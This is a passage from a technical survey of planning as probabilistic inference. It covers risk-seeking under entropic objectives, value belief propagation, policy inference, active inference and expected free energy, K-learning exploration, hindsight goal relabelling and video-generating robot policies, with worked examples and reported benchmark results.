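The search can choose a q that makes good outcomes more likely than they are under the true dynamics, with a penalty of 1/λ per nat of divergence. As λ goes to 0, the penalty becomes infinite, so q has to use the true dynamics and the objective becomes the expected return. The search is then a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem that textbooks already use for planning.

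The safe action is worth 1 at every λ, because its payoff is certain. The gamble's value depends on λ:

| λ | Value of the gamble | Choice of exact planning |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −0.40 | safe |
| 0.1 | −0.21 | safe |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | safe |
| 0.47 | 1.00 | indifferent |
| 1 | 2.72 | gamble |

The two actions are equally good when 0.1 × e^(4λ) + 0.9 × e^(−2λ) = 1, which gives λ ≈ 0.47. Above that value, exact planning always chooses the gamble and earns −0.4 on average. At λ = 1, plain conditioning does better, earning −0.19 on average, because it leaves some probability on the safe action. So choosing the right type of inference does not by itself remove risk-seeking. The entropy term changes how the calculation treats the agent's actions, but its treatment of luck still depends on λ.

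Abrupt switches like this one are typical. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that only finitely many policies are optimal as the risk parameter varies. They call the values where the best policy changes *breakpoints*. The two-action example has a breakpoint at 0.47. Any positive λ below the first breakpoint therefore gives a policy that also maximizes expected return, but where that breakpoint falls depends on the problem.

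### Reacting to events

Marginal MAP fails in a different way. Suppose an agent can either take a reliable route that reaches the goal with probability 0.7 or open a door that leads at random to one of two rooms, each of which needs a different next move. An agent that looks around after opening the door always succeeds. But a fixed sequence such as "open the door, then turn left" works only half the time, so marginal MAP chooses the reliable route. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes a similar case, in which every fixed plan beginning with the good first action looks poor.

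Replanning after each step doesn't solve this, because the agent has to choose its first action before it learns anything. The problem appears in the formula as the difference B − A, which measures how much the action depends on the state. Marginal MAP subtracts this difference from the planning entropy, and at its optimum the actions don't depend on the state.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a test in which an agent can choose how much it will need to react. The agent moves among six locations and must be at the goal on the last of seven time steps. It also controls a knob, which starts at its highest setting, where the agent can jump to any location. The right action there depends on the agent's current location, which it cannot know in advance because some moves scatter it at random. Turning the knob down makes jumps land on the goal whatever the agent does, but cuts the final reward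 from 1 to 0.33.

The paper's own method left the knob alone, waited, and jumped to the goal at the last moment for a reward of 1. An idealized version of SOGBOFA spent its first five actions turning the knob down to zero and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The designers chose this problem to expose the weakness, and they note that adding states and lengthening the horizon would make the gap arbitrarily large.

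### Value belief propagation

The method that passed this test is *value belief propagation*. In a small problem it is the familiar backward calculation with one change. Where marginal inference averages the messages over actions, value belief propagation takes the largest:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

m(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

These updates apply when λ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end. That reward enters through the last message. For small problems the method is exact, and it is equivalent to value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Forward messages then give the probability that the best policy visits each state.

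The new method is meant for *factored* problems, in which the state consists of many variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint settings, so a planner can't list them all. But if each variable depends on only a few others, the planner can pass messages between neighbouring variables instead of building the full table. The amount of computation then grows exponentially only with the number of variables each one directly depends on.

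However, the answer is approximate, and the messages may never converge. To keep the messages well defined, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mix a small fraction ε of the marginal entropy into the planning entropy. This is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with temperature ε/λ, so the soft policies of Levine's framework lie between planning and marginal inference. A simpler variant drops a correction for dependence between variables. It always finds its optimum, but that optimum can overestimate the best achievable return.

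For a broader comparison, the researchers generated 5,000 factored problems with random dynamics, four time steps and a single reward at the end. The problems were small enough to compute the exact answer for every type of inference. They ranged from nearly deterministic to very random, as measured by the average entropy of the transitions on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most random problems, value belief propagation chose better actions than the exact versions of all the familiar types of inference, even though it is an approximation. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The theory predicts this, because the types of inference agree in such problems and the only difference left is value belief propagation's approximation error.

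The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems each and 40 steps per run. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best earlier methods in the four domains that score below 0.05 on the scale of randomness. It clearly outperformed SOGBOFA in the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23). None of the domains is as random as the synthetic problems in which the method did best, so the competition results support the theory but are not a strong test of it.

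For these runs the researchers rescaled the rewards to span a range of 1 and set λ to 0.3, because the messages often failed to converge when λ was exactly zero. If we rescale the two-action example in the same way, the choice switches to the gamble at a λ of about 2.8, so 0.3 is well below the switching point.

Later experiments give mixed evidence about how much the change of entropy matters. Nuijten and colleagues tested the change while extending the approach to active inference, a theory in which agents also value gathering information. In a task where an agent with a narrow field of view must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 4 to 89 per cent. But in a version of the knob test where the agent first had to look up which location was the goal, the average reward fell from 0.33 to 0.18. The corrected planner didn't look up the goal and often gambled on a location.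 *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same change as a penalty on action entropy and reports only modest gains from it in three other grid worlds.

### Inferring policies instead of trajectories

In February 2026 David Tolpin, who had earlier criticized soft policies with Dobkin, proposed changing what the inference is about. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the whole policy as the unknown. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard name for a decision problem with states, actions, chance and rewards.) Each deterministic policy gets a probability that grows exponentially with its expected return J:

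P(π) ∝ exp( J(π) )

The important change is that Tolpin averages over luck before taking the exponential of the return, so a rare jackpot counts only in proportion to its probability. Methods with optimality variables take the exponential of each trajectory's return first and then average. In the two-action example, Tolpin's order raises the safe action's probability from 0.15 to 0.80. It keeps ordinary expected return as the standard for judging policies, but the planner must do much of its work, evaluating each policy, to compute the weights before any inference over policies begins.

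For a single decision, policy inference gives the same result as the soft policy with fixed dynamics. The two differ when an agent can return to the same state. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward and returns the agent to the start half the time. Policy inference gives the rewarding action a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73, while maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives it 0.55. The maximum-entropy agent chooses again on each visit and earns another entropy bonus for doing so, which makes returning valuable. A deterministic policy repeats its earlier choice, so returning has no such value.

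Most problems have far too many policies to list, so Tolpin approximates the distribution by simulation. Ten simulated agents move through the problem together, and those that collect more reward are more likely to be copied. A neural network learns to propose their actions. Each agent must repeat its earlier choice when it returns to a state. Agents that take the same action in the same state on the same visit also get the same outcome, so that none of them is copied just for being luckier. Removing this last rule made the method too optimistic about luck again. In a slippery grid with a swamp beside the start, the policy learned without the rule often risked the swamp by taking the shortest path to the goal, while the policy learned with it mostly moved away from the swamp first.

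Tolpin compared policy inference with soft actor-critic over 25 training runs each. In blackjack, where the best possible average return is −0.06, policy inference averaged −0.19 and soft actor-critic −0.32 at its default temperature of 1. Multiplying the rewards by 100 improved policy inference to −0.12, while lowering soft actor-critic's temperature to 0.01 improved it to −0.08. In a degree-planning task, soft actor-critic clearly did better on one of the three easiest problems, policy inference did better on another, and they were close on the third. Neither was reliable on harder problems. Tolpin presents this as a comparison of two objectives and does not claim that policy inference achieves higher returns.

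Policy inference also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the answer in ordinary planning, but in policy inference it concentrates more probability on the best policies. Tolpin accepts this and interprets the size of a reward as the strength of a preference. In a driving task with flat tyres and a limited supply of spares, policy inference with the original rewards had an average return of −0.80 on the easiest problem, against 1.27 for soft actor-critic. Dividing the rewards by five raised policy inference's average return to 1.07. Under exact inference, smaller rewards should lower the return, so the poor result probably comes from the simulation method and not from inferring policies.

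## Active inference and goals written as expected observations

Unlike the methods so far, which turn a reward into a probability, *active inference* starts from probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain. An agent's goals are part of what it expects to observe, and it acts to make those expectations come true. Someone who expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and feels cold can remove the mismatch by putting on a coat. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference and notes that it needs no explicit reward function.

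The theory rests on Friston's *free energy principle*, according to which anything that keeps itself intact in a changing environment, such as a cell or a brain, behaves as if it were keeping its *surprise* low. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent's model gives to o, so less probable observations are more surprising. Being out of water is very surprising for a fish in this technical sense, regardless of what the fish feels.

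### Free energy and expected free energy

Surprise is often hard to compute, because the agent has to add up the probability of o over every hidden state s that could have caused it. *Variational free energy* is a substitute that the agent can compute from a belief q(s) about the hidden state:

F(q) = average under q of [ log q(s) − log p(o, s) ] = D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − log p(o)

A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The two are equal when q is the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

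Suppose an agent faces two levers. The better one pays out with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the better one. It pulls the left lever and gets a payout. The probability of this was 0.5, so the surprise is log 2, or 0.69. By Bayes' rule, the left lever is now the better one with probability 0.75. If the agent adopts that belief, its free energy is also 0.69. If it keeps its 50:50 belief, its free energy is 0.84. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, whereas action lowers it by changing what the agent observes.

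When an agent plans, it has to score observations that it has not yet made. For this, active inference uses *expected free energy*. In the form that Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) use in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, it is

G(plan) = − average of log goal(o) − average of D( q(s | o) ‖ q(s | plan) )

Here goal(o) is the distribution of observations the agent wants, and both averages are over the observations it predicts under the plan. The first term is low when the plan leads to desired observations. The second term measures how far the observation would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Because of its minus sign, a plan scores better if the agent would learn more by following it.

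Suppose the agent's beliefs are 50:50 again, and it can either pull a lever or read a label that names the better lever. The reward is 1 for a payout, −1 for no payout and 0 for reading the label. If goal(o) is proportional to the exponential of the reward, its logarithm is the reward minus a constant, which can be ignored because it is the same for every option.

| First action | Expected reward | Information gain | Total (higher is better) |
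|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Read the label | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Either result of a pull moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.75, but the label moves it to 1, so the agent looks at the label first. Nuijten and colleagues ran a similar test in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm held it. With the information terms, their agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Without them, it never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

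The lever example also shows a weakness of information gain, which counts changes of belief whether or not they are useful. The agent would read the label first even if doing so reduced its reward by as much as 0.56. If it has only one action left, this is a waste, because it can't use what it learns. With two actions left, the label is useful. Reading it and then pulling the better lever earns 0.5 on average, while pulling twice and learning from the first result earns 0.25. A planner that maximizes expected reward would therefore give up at most 0.25 to read the label, but one that minimizes expected free energy would give up as much as 0.71. The amount the second planner would give up also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten cuts the figure of 0.56 to 0.056 in the original units.

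### Where the goal enters the model

With Levine's optimality variable, the goal is a likelihood, the probability of success given a state and an action. Active inference adds no such variable and encodes the goal as a prior over observations. Millidge and colleagues show that this choice changes what the agent seeks. An agent with optimality variables and fixed dynamics maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, so it explores at random. If states are hidden, it also favours states that produce precise observations. An active inference agent maximizes expected reward plus information gain, so it explores what it doesn't know.

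The extra term comes from Bayes' rule, p(o | s) = p(o) × p(s | o) / p(s). The likelihood p(o | s) and the prior over observations p(o) differ by the ratio p(s | o) / p(s), whose average logarithm is the information gain. If the goal is written as the likelihood instead of the prior, the information gain disappears. The objective can then match the one that uses optimality variables in a fully observable environment.

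In the two-action example, the payoff is the observation and nothing else is hidden, so the information the agent gains from seeing the payoff equals the payoff's entropy. This is 0.33 nats for the gamble and zero for the safe action. The gamble therefore scores −0.4 + 0.33 = −0.07, and the safe action scores 1. An agent that chooses actions in proportion to exp(−G) gambles about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent under plain conditioning and 20 per cent with the dynamics held fixed. Active inference avoids most of the optimism about luck because it averages the reward over predicted outcomes before taking the exponential, but it still slightly favours actions whose outcomes it cannot predict.

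A working active-inference agent still needs a world model and a separate description of its goal, even if the notation combines them. The lever calculation, for example, needed the actual chance of a payout, which was 0.5 whatever the agent preferred. Millidge and colleagues describe the active-inference model as biased because it predicts that the agent's preferences will come true, whereas control as inference keeps an unbiased model separate from the goal. Anyone who used the biased model as a forecast would mostly learn what the agent wants.

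### Luck and ignorance

Information is especially valuable when the agent doesn't know how its environment works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that standard control as inference ignores this value. In its example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. A mystery action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the mystery action first, then repeat it if the reward is 2 and otherwise switch to the action that gives 1. Compared with an agent that knew the mystery action's reward from the start, this strategy loses 3 in the bad case and nothing in the good case. Its average loss, or *regret*, is 1.5.

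A soft policy weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward, which is 0 for the mystery action. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries the mystery action about once in 25 rounds. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces this to about once in 1,300. Even at the best temperature, the average regret grows in proportion to the number of actions. *Thompson sampling*, an older method, draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Its average regret is 2, however many actions there are.

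O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning was an inference problem all along, provided that the inference includes the agent's own future actions and observations. An exact solution would give information its proper value, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. Their remedy is *K-learning*, an approximation that O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. For a single choice, it weights each action by

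weight(a) = average over the agent's beliefs of exp( β × Q(a) )

where Q(a) is the action's true expected reward and β is one divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the mystery action's weight is ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the action that pays 1. With ten actions, the agent tries it 13 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 0.2 it does so 89 per cent of the time. The average regret is at most 2.2.

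K-learning also averages exponentials, the operation that caused optimism about luck, but applies it to the agent's ignorance instead of to chance. This makes sense because an agent that discovers that the mystery action gives a reward of 2 can choose it in every later round. By contrast, winning the gamble in the two-action example doesn't make another win more likely.

For problems with many steps, K-learning uses a modified soft Bellman equation:

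K(s, a) = estimated reward + σ²β / (2n(s, a)) + Σ estimated p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V is a soft maximum of K over actions, n(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and σ sets the size of the bonus, which shrinks as the agent gains experience. K-learning also changes β on a set schedule. Its upper bound on average regret matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

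The researchers also tested the methods on DeepSea, an N-by-N grid through which the agent falls one row at a time, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner. The number of attempts an agent needs when exploring at random grows exponentially with N. K-learning and Thompson sampling handled large grids, with both tables of values and small neural networks, but the soft method did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that soft methods work very well where exploration is easy, and they leave open how well K-learning scales to large, complex problems.

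K-learning and active inference value different kinds of exploration. K-learning favours actions that might themselves yield high reward. In the lever example, it gives an agent no reason to read the label if the agent already knows that reading it earns 0. Expected free energy does give the agent a reason, although it can overvalue the information.

### Where the information term comes from

Friston and colleagues justified expected free energy by arguing that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore choose plans that minimize free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this argument leads more naturally to a different formula. Let m(o, s) be the agent's model with the goal built in. The two candidates are

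free energy of the future = average of [ log q(s | o) − log m(o, s) ]

expected free energy = average of [ log q(s | plan) − log m(o, s) ]

Ordinary free energy and the free energy of the future both use the agent's belief after an observation, while expected free energy uses the belief before it. Expected free energy and the free energy of the future differ by exactly the information gain, so the reward for exploring comes from how expected free energy is defined.

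Without that addition, the agent has no reason to look. If the goal enters as a likelihood, the free energy of the future penalizes information gain, the result Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley emphasize. If it enters as a prior over observations and inference is exact, the formula reduces to expected reward, up to sign and a constant. Pulling a lever and reading the label then both score 0. The free energy of the future is still never lower than the expected surprise, which is the property that made free energy useful. Expected free energy is usually lower than the expected surprise, so making it small does not guarantee that surprise will be small.

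Their alternative minimizes the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This objective also includes the information gain, and it becomes ordinary free energy once the agent has made the observation. But it also rewards noisy observations. In the lever example, the noise in the payouts adds 0.56 to the score for pulling a lever, which then ties with reading the label at 0.69. The proposal has a clearer derivation than expected free energy but is a worse guide to action in this case.

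Supporters have since offered another derivation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to a later version of the free energy principle that deals with whole paths through time. In June 2026, Nuijten and colleagues instead listed exactly what has to be added to ordinary free energy. Summed over time steps, the additions are

H(a | s) − H(s′ | s, a) + 2H(o | s, θ) − H(o | s)

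where H is average entropy and θ stands for fixed facts that the agent does not know, such as the layout of a maze. The first term is the correction that turns marginal inference into planning. The other three turn free energy into expected free energy. Together, the two observation terms penalize *ambiguity*, which is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the layout, and reward *novelty*, which is what an observation would reveal about the layout. An agent without the planning correction values information but doesn't properly optimize a policy, while an agent with only that correction ignores the value of information.

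This makes the assumptions much clearer, but it doesn't remove the objection, because the information terms are still added to free energy and justified by the behaviour they produce.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the terms in three grid worlds, running each method for 1,000 episodes. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it senses poorly from a distance, and one scan makes all later readings nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check a rock's quality with a noisy sensor, collect the rock, or leave for a guaranteed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan sharpens its readings for only one step.

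| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added terms | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state-transition term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active-inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method did well in Frozen Lake because scanning there reduces ambiguity for the rest of the episode. In the other two worlds, a check or scan gives only a brief reading, which is useful for what it reveals about the rocks or the layout. In RockSample, the full method checked rocks and collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones, while every other method went straight to the exit.

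These results are good evidence for the novelty term but weak evidence that both corrections are necessary. Every method except the first includes the planning correction, so no run tests the information terms without it. The support for combining the two corrections comes mainly from the derivation. In the earlier task with a key and a locked door, the method with information terms succeeded no more often than the method with only the planning correction.

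The baselines are also handicapped because all the methods hold their beliefs about θ fixed while planning, so a baseline cannot account for how checking a rock would change its later choices. A reward-maximizing planner that accounted for this would have a reason to check even without an information term. The experiments therefore show that information terms help planners that don't account for their own learning, but they don't compare active inference with a planner that does.

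### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that active inference can choose reward-maximizing actions under three conditions. The agent must know the environment's dynamics and rewards, its inferences about hidden states must be exact, and its goal distribution must put all its probability on the most rewarding outcomes, which is the zero-temperature limit. In that limit, the entropy and ambiguity terms in the score only decide between plans with equal expected reward.

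Even then, the standard algorithm is optimal only when it plans one step ahead. It scores every fixed sequence of actions and adds up the exponentiated scores of all sequences that begin with the same action. The sum includes sequences that a sensible agent would abandon after seeing what happened. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a recursive version, which assumes that each later action will be the best one available at the time. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version is optimal for any finite horizon, because at zero temperature it becomes the ordinary method of planning backward from the last step. In practice, the recursive algorithm usually approximates its inferences, so how close it comes to optimal depends on how good the approximation is.

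The difference shows in the version of the knob test where the agent must look up its goal. Nuijten and colleagues found that the standard algorithm looked up the goal in 66 per cent of episodes and earned 0.56 on average. The recursive algorithm always looked it up and earned 0.96, and Nuijten and colleagues' own method earned 1.00.

A planner that accounts for how it will respond to future observations already values information for the reward it will bring. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that expected free energy approximates the best reward-seeking policy through this value of information. The information term in expected free energy thus replaces a calculation that often takes too much computation to do in full. How well it does so depends on the problem and on the scale of the rewards.

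### The algorithm and the brain

Active inference can be used as an algorithm whether or not brains work this way. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which it often matched reinforcement learning on reward-collecting tasks and sometimes beat it, with marked improvements in environments that kept changing. They say that scaling it to the harder problems that reinforcement learning handles is an open issue, because the number of action sequences grows quickly. They suggest planning at several levels of detail, searching only part of the tree of options, or training neural networks to plan.

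The claim about brains needs different evidence. Friston has said that the free energy principle cannot be falsified, and that only hypotheses about how a brain might carry it out can be tested. Da Costa and colleagues point to experiments in which people explored both at random and in search of information, and kept their options open. This counts against the idea that people just take the action with the highest immediate reward. But it doesn't single out active inference, because exploring usually earns more reward in the long run, and other methods also recommend it. A more telling test would offer people information they cannot use, like the label when only one pull remains, and see whether they would give up reward to get it.

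The mathematics of the principle is also in dispute. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept a technical critique's results for linear systems but deny that those results undermine the principle. Even if the mathematics is sound, it may reveal little about mechanism. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that minimized free energy equals surprise as a matter of algebra, so the equality is not evidence that a physical system contains a model of its surroundings, updates beliefs or minimizes free energy.

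## Learning to reach goals by relabelling past behaviour

An active inference agent needs a goal before it acts, but with *hindsight relabelling* an engineer can choose the goal for a training example afterwards. Suppose a robot tries to slide a puck to a mark on a table, and the puck stops 20 centimetres to the right of it. The attempt failed, but it is a good example of how to slide a puck to the place where it stopped. The engineer can change the recorded goal from the mark to that place and train the robot on the attempt as a success. After enough misses in different directions, the robot has examples for most of the table, including the mark.

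Relabelling works because the goal influences which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. The friction of the table is the same wherever the robot is aiming. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling used this fact to relabel experience, and researchers have since used relabelled data to estimate the value of actions and to imitate them.

### Values or imitation

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, gave relabelled data to a standard value-learning algorithm. The agent stores each step of an attempt with the original goal, and again with one or more goals that it reached in the same attempt. It recomputes the reward for each goal, for example 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. A neural network then learns Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) calls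 this the most common form of relabelling and notes that it assumes a binary reward and a rule that maps each state to the goal it achieves.

Relabelling is most useful when success is rare. In one test, the state was a row of bits, each action flipped one bit, and the goal was a randomly chosen row. The standard algorithm could solve this for rows of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place a box. Their algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. A physical robot then succeeded at picking and placing in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to the observations.

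Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped the value function. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, repeats four steps:

1. Choose a goal and follow the current policy for T steps.
2. For every pair of times in the attempt, store the earlier state and action, the later state as the goal g, and the number of steps h between them.
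3. Train the policy on all stored examples to predict the action from the state, g and h.
4. Return to the first step with the new policy.

The loss in the third step is the usual one for a predictor:

loss = − average over stored examples of log π(a | s, g, h)

An attempt of 50 steps gives 1,225 examples, and the method uses no reward. In five simulated tasks, it generally did as well as or better than Hindsight Experience Replay and a standard method without relabelling. It did slightly worse only at opening a door. It learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected all the data.

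### An inverse dynamics model over many steps

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the policy copies the frequency of each action among the stored examples with the same s, g and h. Bayes' rule gives that frequency. Leaving h out of the notation, and writing β(a | s) for the behaviour prior,

π(a | s, g) = p(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of being at g after h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as it did in the data. When h is 1, the learned policy is an inverse dynamics model. When h is larger, the policy infers the first action from the start state and the goal reached h steps later. It also conditions on success, but success here is the recorded event of reaching g, so the method doesn't need to introduce an optimality variable.

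As in the commuter's diary, the policy depends on the behaviour prior, and so on who produced the data. Suppose a robot can move a puck to a goal with a firm push, which works 90 per cent of the time, or a flick, which works 30 per cent of the time. If the robot flicked three times out of four, half of its successes were flicks (0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25 × 0.9). The imitator therefore flicks half the time and succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. This is better than the 45 per cent in the data but much worse than the 90 per cent it would get by always pushing. Over several steps, p(g | s, a) also depends on the old behaviour, so a good first action can look bad if clumsy actions usually followed it.

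In a deterministic environment this matters much less. The formula gives zero probability to any action that rules out reaching the goal in time, so an agent that follows it always arrives. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is then optimal if the data include every action in every state. "Optimal" here means being at the goal at the deadline, with no credit for getting there early. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) derives the same loss by minimizing a KL divergence and proposes that the policy should also minimize the expected number of steps to the goal.

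For stochastic environments, Ghosh and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the chance of success. The bound includes a penalty of 4T(T − 1)α², where α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the old one's. Their tasks last 50 steps, so an α of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.98. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees very little unless the policy hardly changes.

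### When imitation makes a policy worse

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that relabelled imitation can make an agent worse at reaching its goals. An agent that practises many goals has a different policy for each one. Relabelling pools all the data, so β(a | s) becomes the average of those policies. Training then reweights this average by the chance of reaching each goal. The reweighting always helps, but sometimes by less than the averaging hurts.

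Their counterexample has one state and two goals, and the returns fall by about 13 per cent. A simpler case shows the same effect. Suppose action x leads to place A with probability 0.6 and to place B otherwise, and action y does the reverse. The agent already chooses x 90 per cent of the time when asked for A, and y 90 per cent of the time when asked for B. If people ask for the two places equally often, the pooled data contain x and y in equal numbers.

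| Policy when the goal is A | Probability of x | Chance of reaching A |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 58% |
| After relabelled imitation | 0.60 | 52% |
| After normalized imitation | 0.93 | 59% |

More rounds of relabelled imitation don't help here, because each round averages the policies back to one half. More data or a larger network wouldn't help either, because the training target is wrong.

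The repair is to train a second network, π_N(a | s), to predict the action without seeing the goal, and then to use

new policy(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

Dividing by π_N removes the averaged prior and leaves a factor proportional to the chance of reaching g. That factor reweights the agent's old policy for the same goal. In the example, repeating the update brings the probability of x ever closer to 1. To prove convergence in general, Eysenbach and colleagues also had to discard relabelled attempts that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or much less likely to produce. They found this step unnecessary in practice and left it out of their experiments.

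Eysenbach and colleagues tested normalization on a small navigation problem in which the agent practised one goal nine times as often as the other. Plain imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal, while the normalized version learned near-optimal routes to both. On the benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues, normalization improved the median result by only 3 per cent. The median improvement was 149 per cent when they skewed the actions in the data and 62 per cent when they skewed the goals. Plain imitation seems to work well when the data are spread evenly over actions and goals, and they suspect that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy for this reason. They expect omitting normalization to do the most harm where goals and starting states vary widely and the dynamics are stochastic.

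### Luck in relabelled data

Stochastic dynamics cause a separate problem for value learning. Suppose an agent in the two-action example takes the gamble 100 times while aiming for a payoff of 5, and wins 10 times. Relabelling adds a second copy of each attempt, with the payoff it reached as the goal. This adds 10 more wins for the goal of 5, while the copies of the 90 losses count as successes for the goal of −1. There are now 20 wins in 110 attempts for the goal of 5, so the agent estimates its chance of winning at 18 per cent instead of 10 per cent. If it had never aimed for 5, the only records for that goal would be the 10 relabelled wins, and the gamble would look certain to succeed.

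The bias arises because the choice of goal depends on the outcome. Choosing the extra goals at random, regardless of what the attempt achieved, would avoid it, but random goals gave the weakest results in tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues. *ARCHER* (2018) compares the bias in Hindsight Experience Replay to hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened.

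Relabelled imitation estimates p(a | s, g) correctly even with stochastic dynamics, but its success rate can't be inferred from its training data. In the example of the firm push and the flick, the imitator learned only from successes but fails 40 per cent of the time.

### Predicting the future first

A many-step inverse dynamics model has to find both a route to the goal and the first action along it. Engineers can split this job between two models. The first predicts the states or video frames between the present and the goal, and the second, a one-step inverse dynamics model, finds the action that leads from each state or frame to the next. Only the second needs data with recorded actions, and its task is the same for every goal. The first can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful.

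In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an inverse dynamics model on a small set of Minecraft recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements. They used this model to infer the actions in a huge collection of online videos, then trained a policy to imitate those actions. This gave them a behaviour prior with some ability to play the game, which they fine-tuned for tasks too hard to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

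*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023) used the split for control. Its system, UniPi, received an instruction in words, generated a video of a robot carrying it out, and recovered the actions from the video. The most realistic videos could take a minute to generate. In a reimplementation for *Any-point Trajectory Modeling for Policy Learning* (2024), each video took about 8 seconds to generate. The robot then carried out the whole plan without using new observations, so if a puck slipped, the rest of the plan no longer fitted the situation.

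### Generating video and actions together

Newer systems often put both jobs in one network. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It produces short stretches of future video and the matching actions together, and its designers describe this as a product of the two parts of the split design:

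p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

After each stretch of video, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real camera images so that errors don't accumulate. With heavy optimization, it runs about seven times a second. On ten kinds of task absent from its training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed an average of 39.5 per cent of the steps, compared with 16.3 per cent for the best competitor, which had no video prediction. In a separate test on another robot, DreamZero made 49 per cent progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5 per cent of them.

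*Cosmos Policy* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller video generator to produce actions, future camera images and an estimate of future reward. It compares its results with those of UVA and UWM, two joint models from 2025 that did not start from a pretrained video generator. *RAP-WAM* (October 2026) trains on the model's own predicted frames and concentrates on the parts of the video that respond to the robot's actions.

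| System | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UVA | 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 50.0% |
| UWM | The same kitchen tasks | 60.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | The same kitchen tasks | 67.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks | 98.5% |
| DreamZero | 20 unfamiliar tasks on a real arm | 22.5% |
| RAP-WAM | 15 tasks on real robots | 89.0% |
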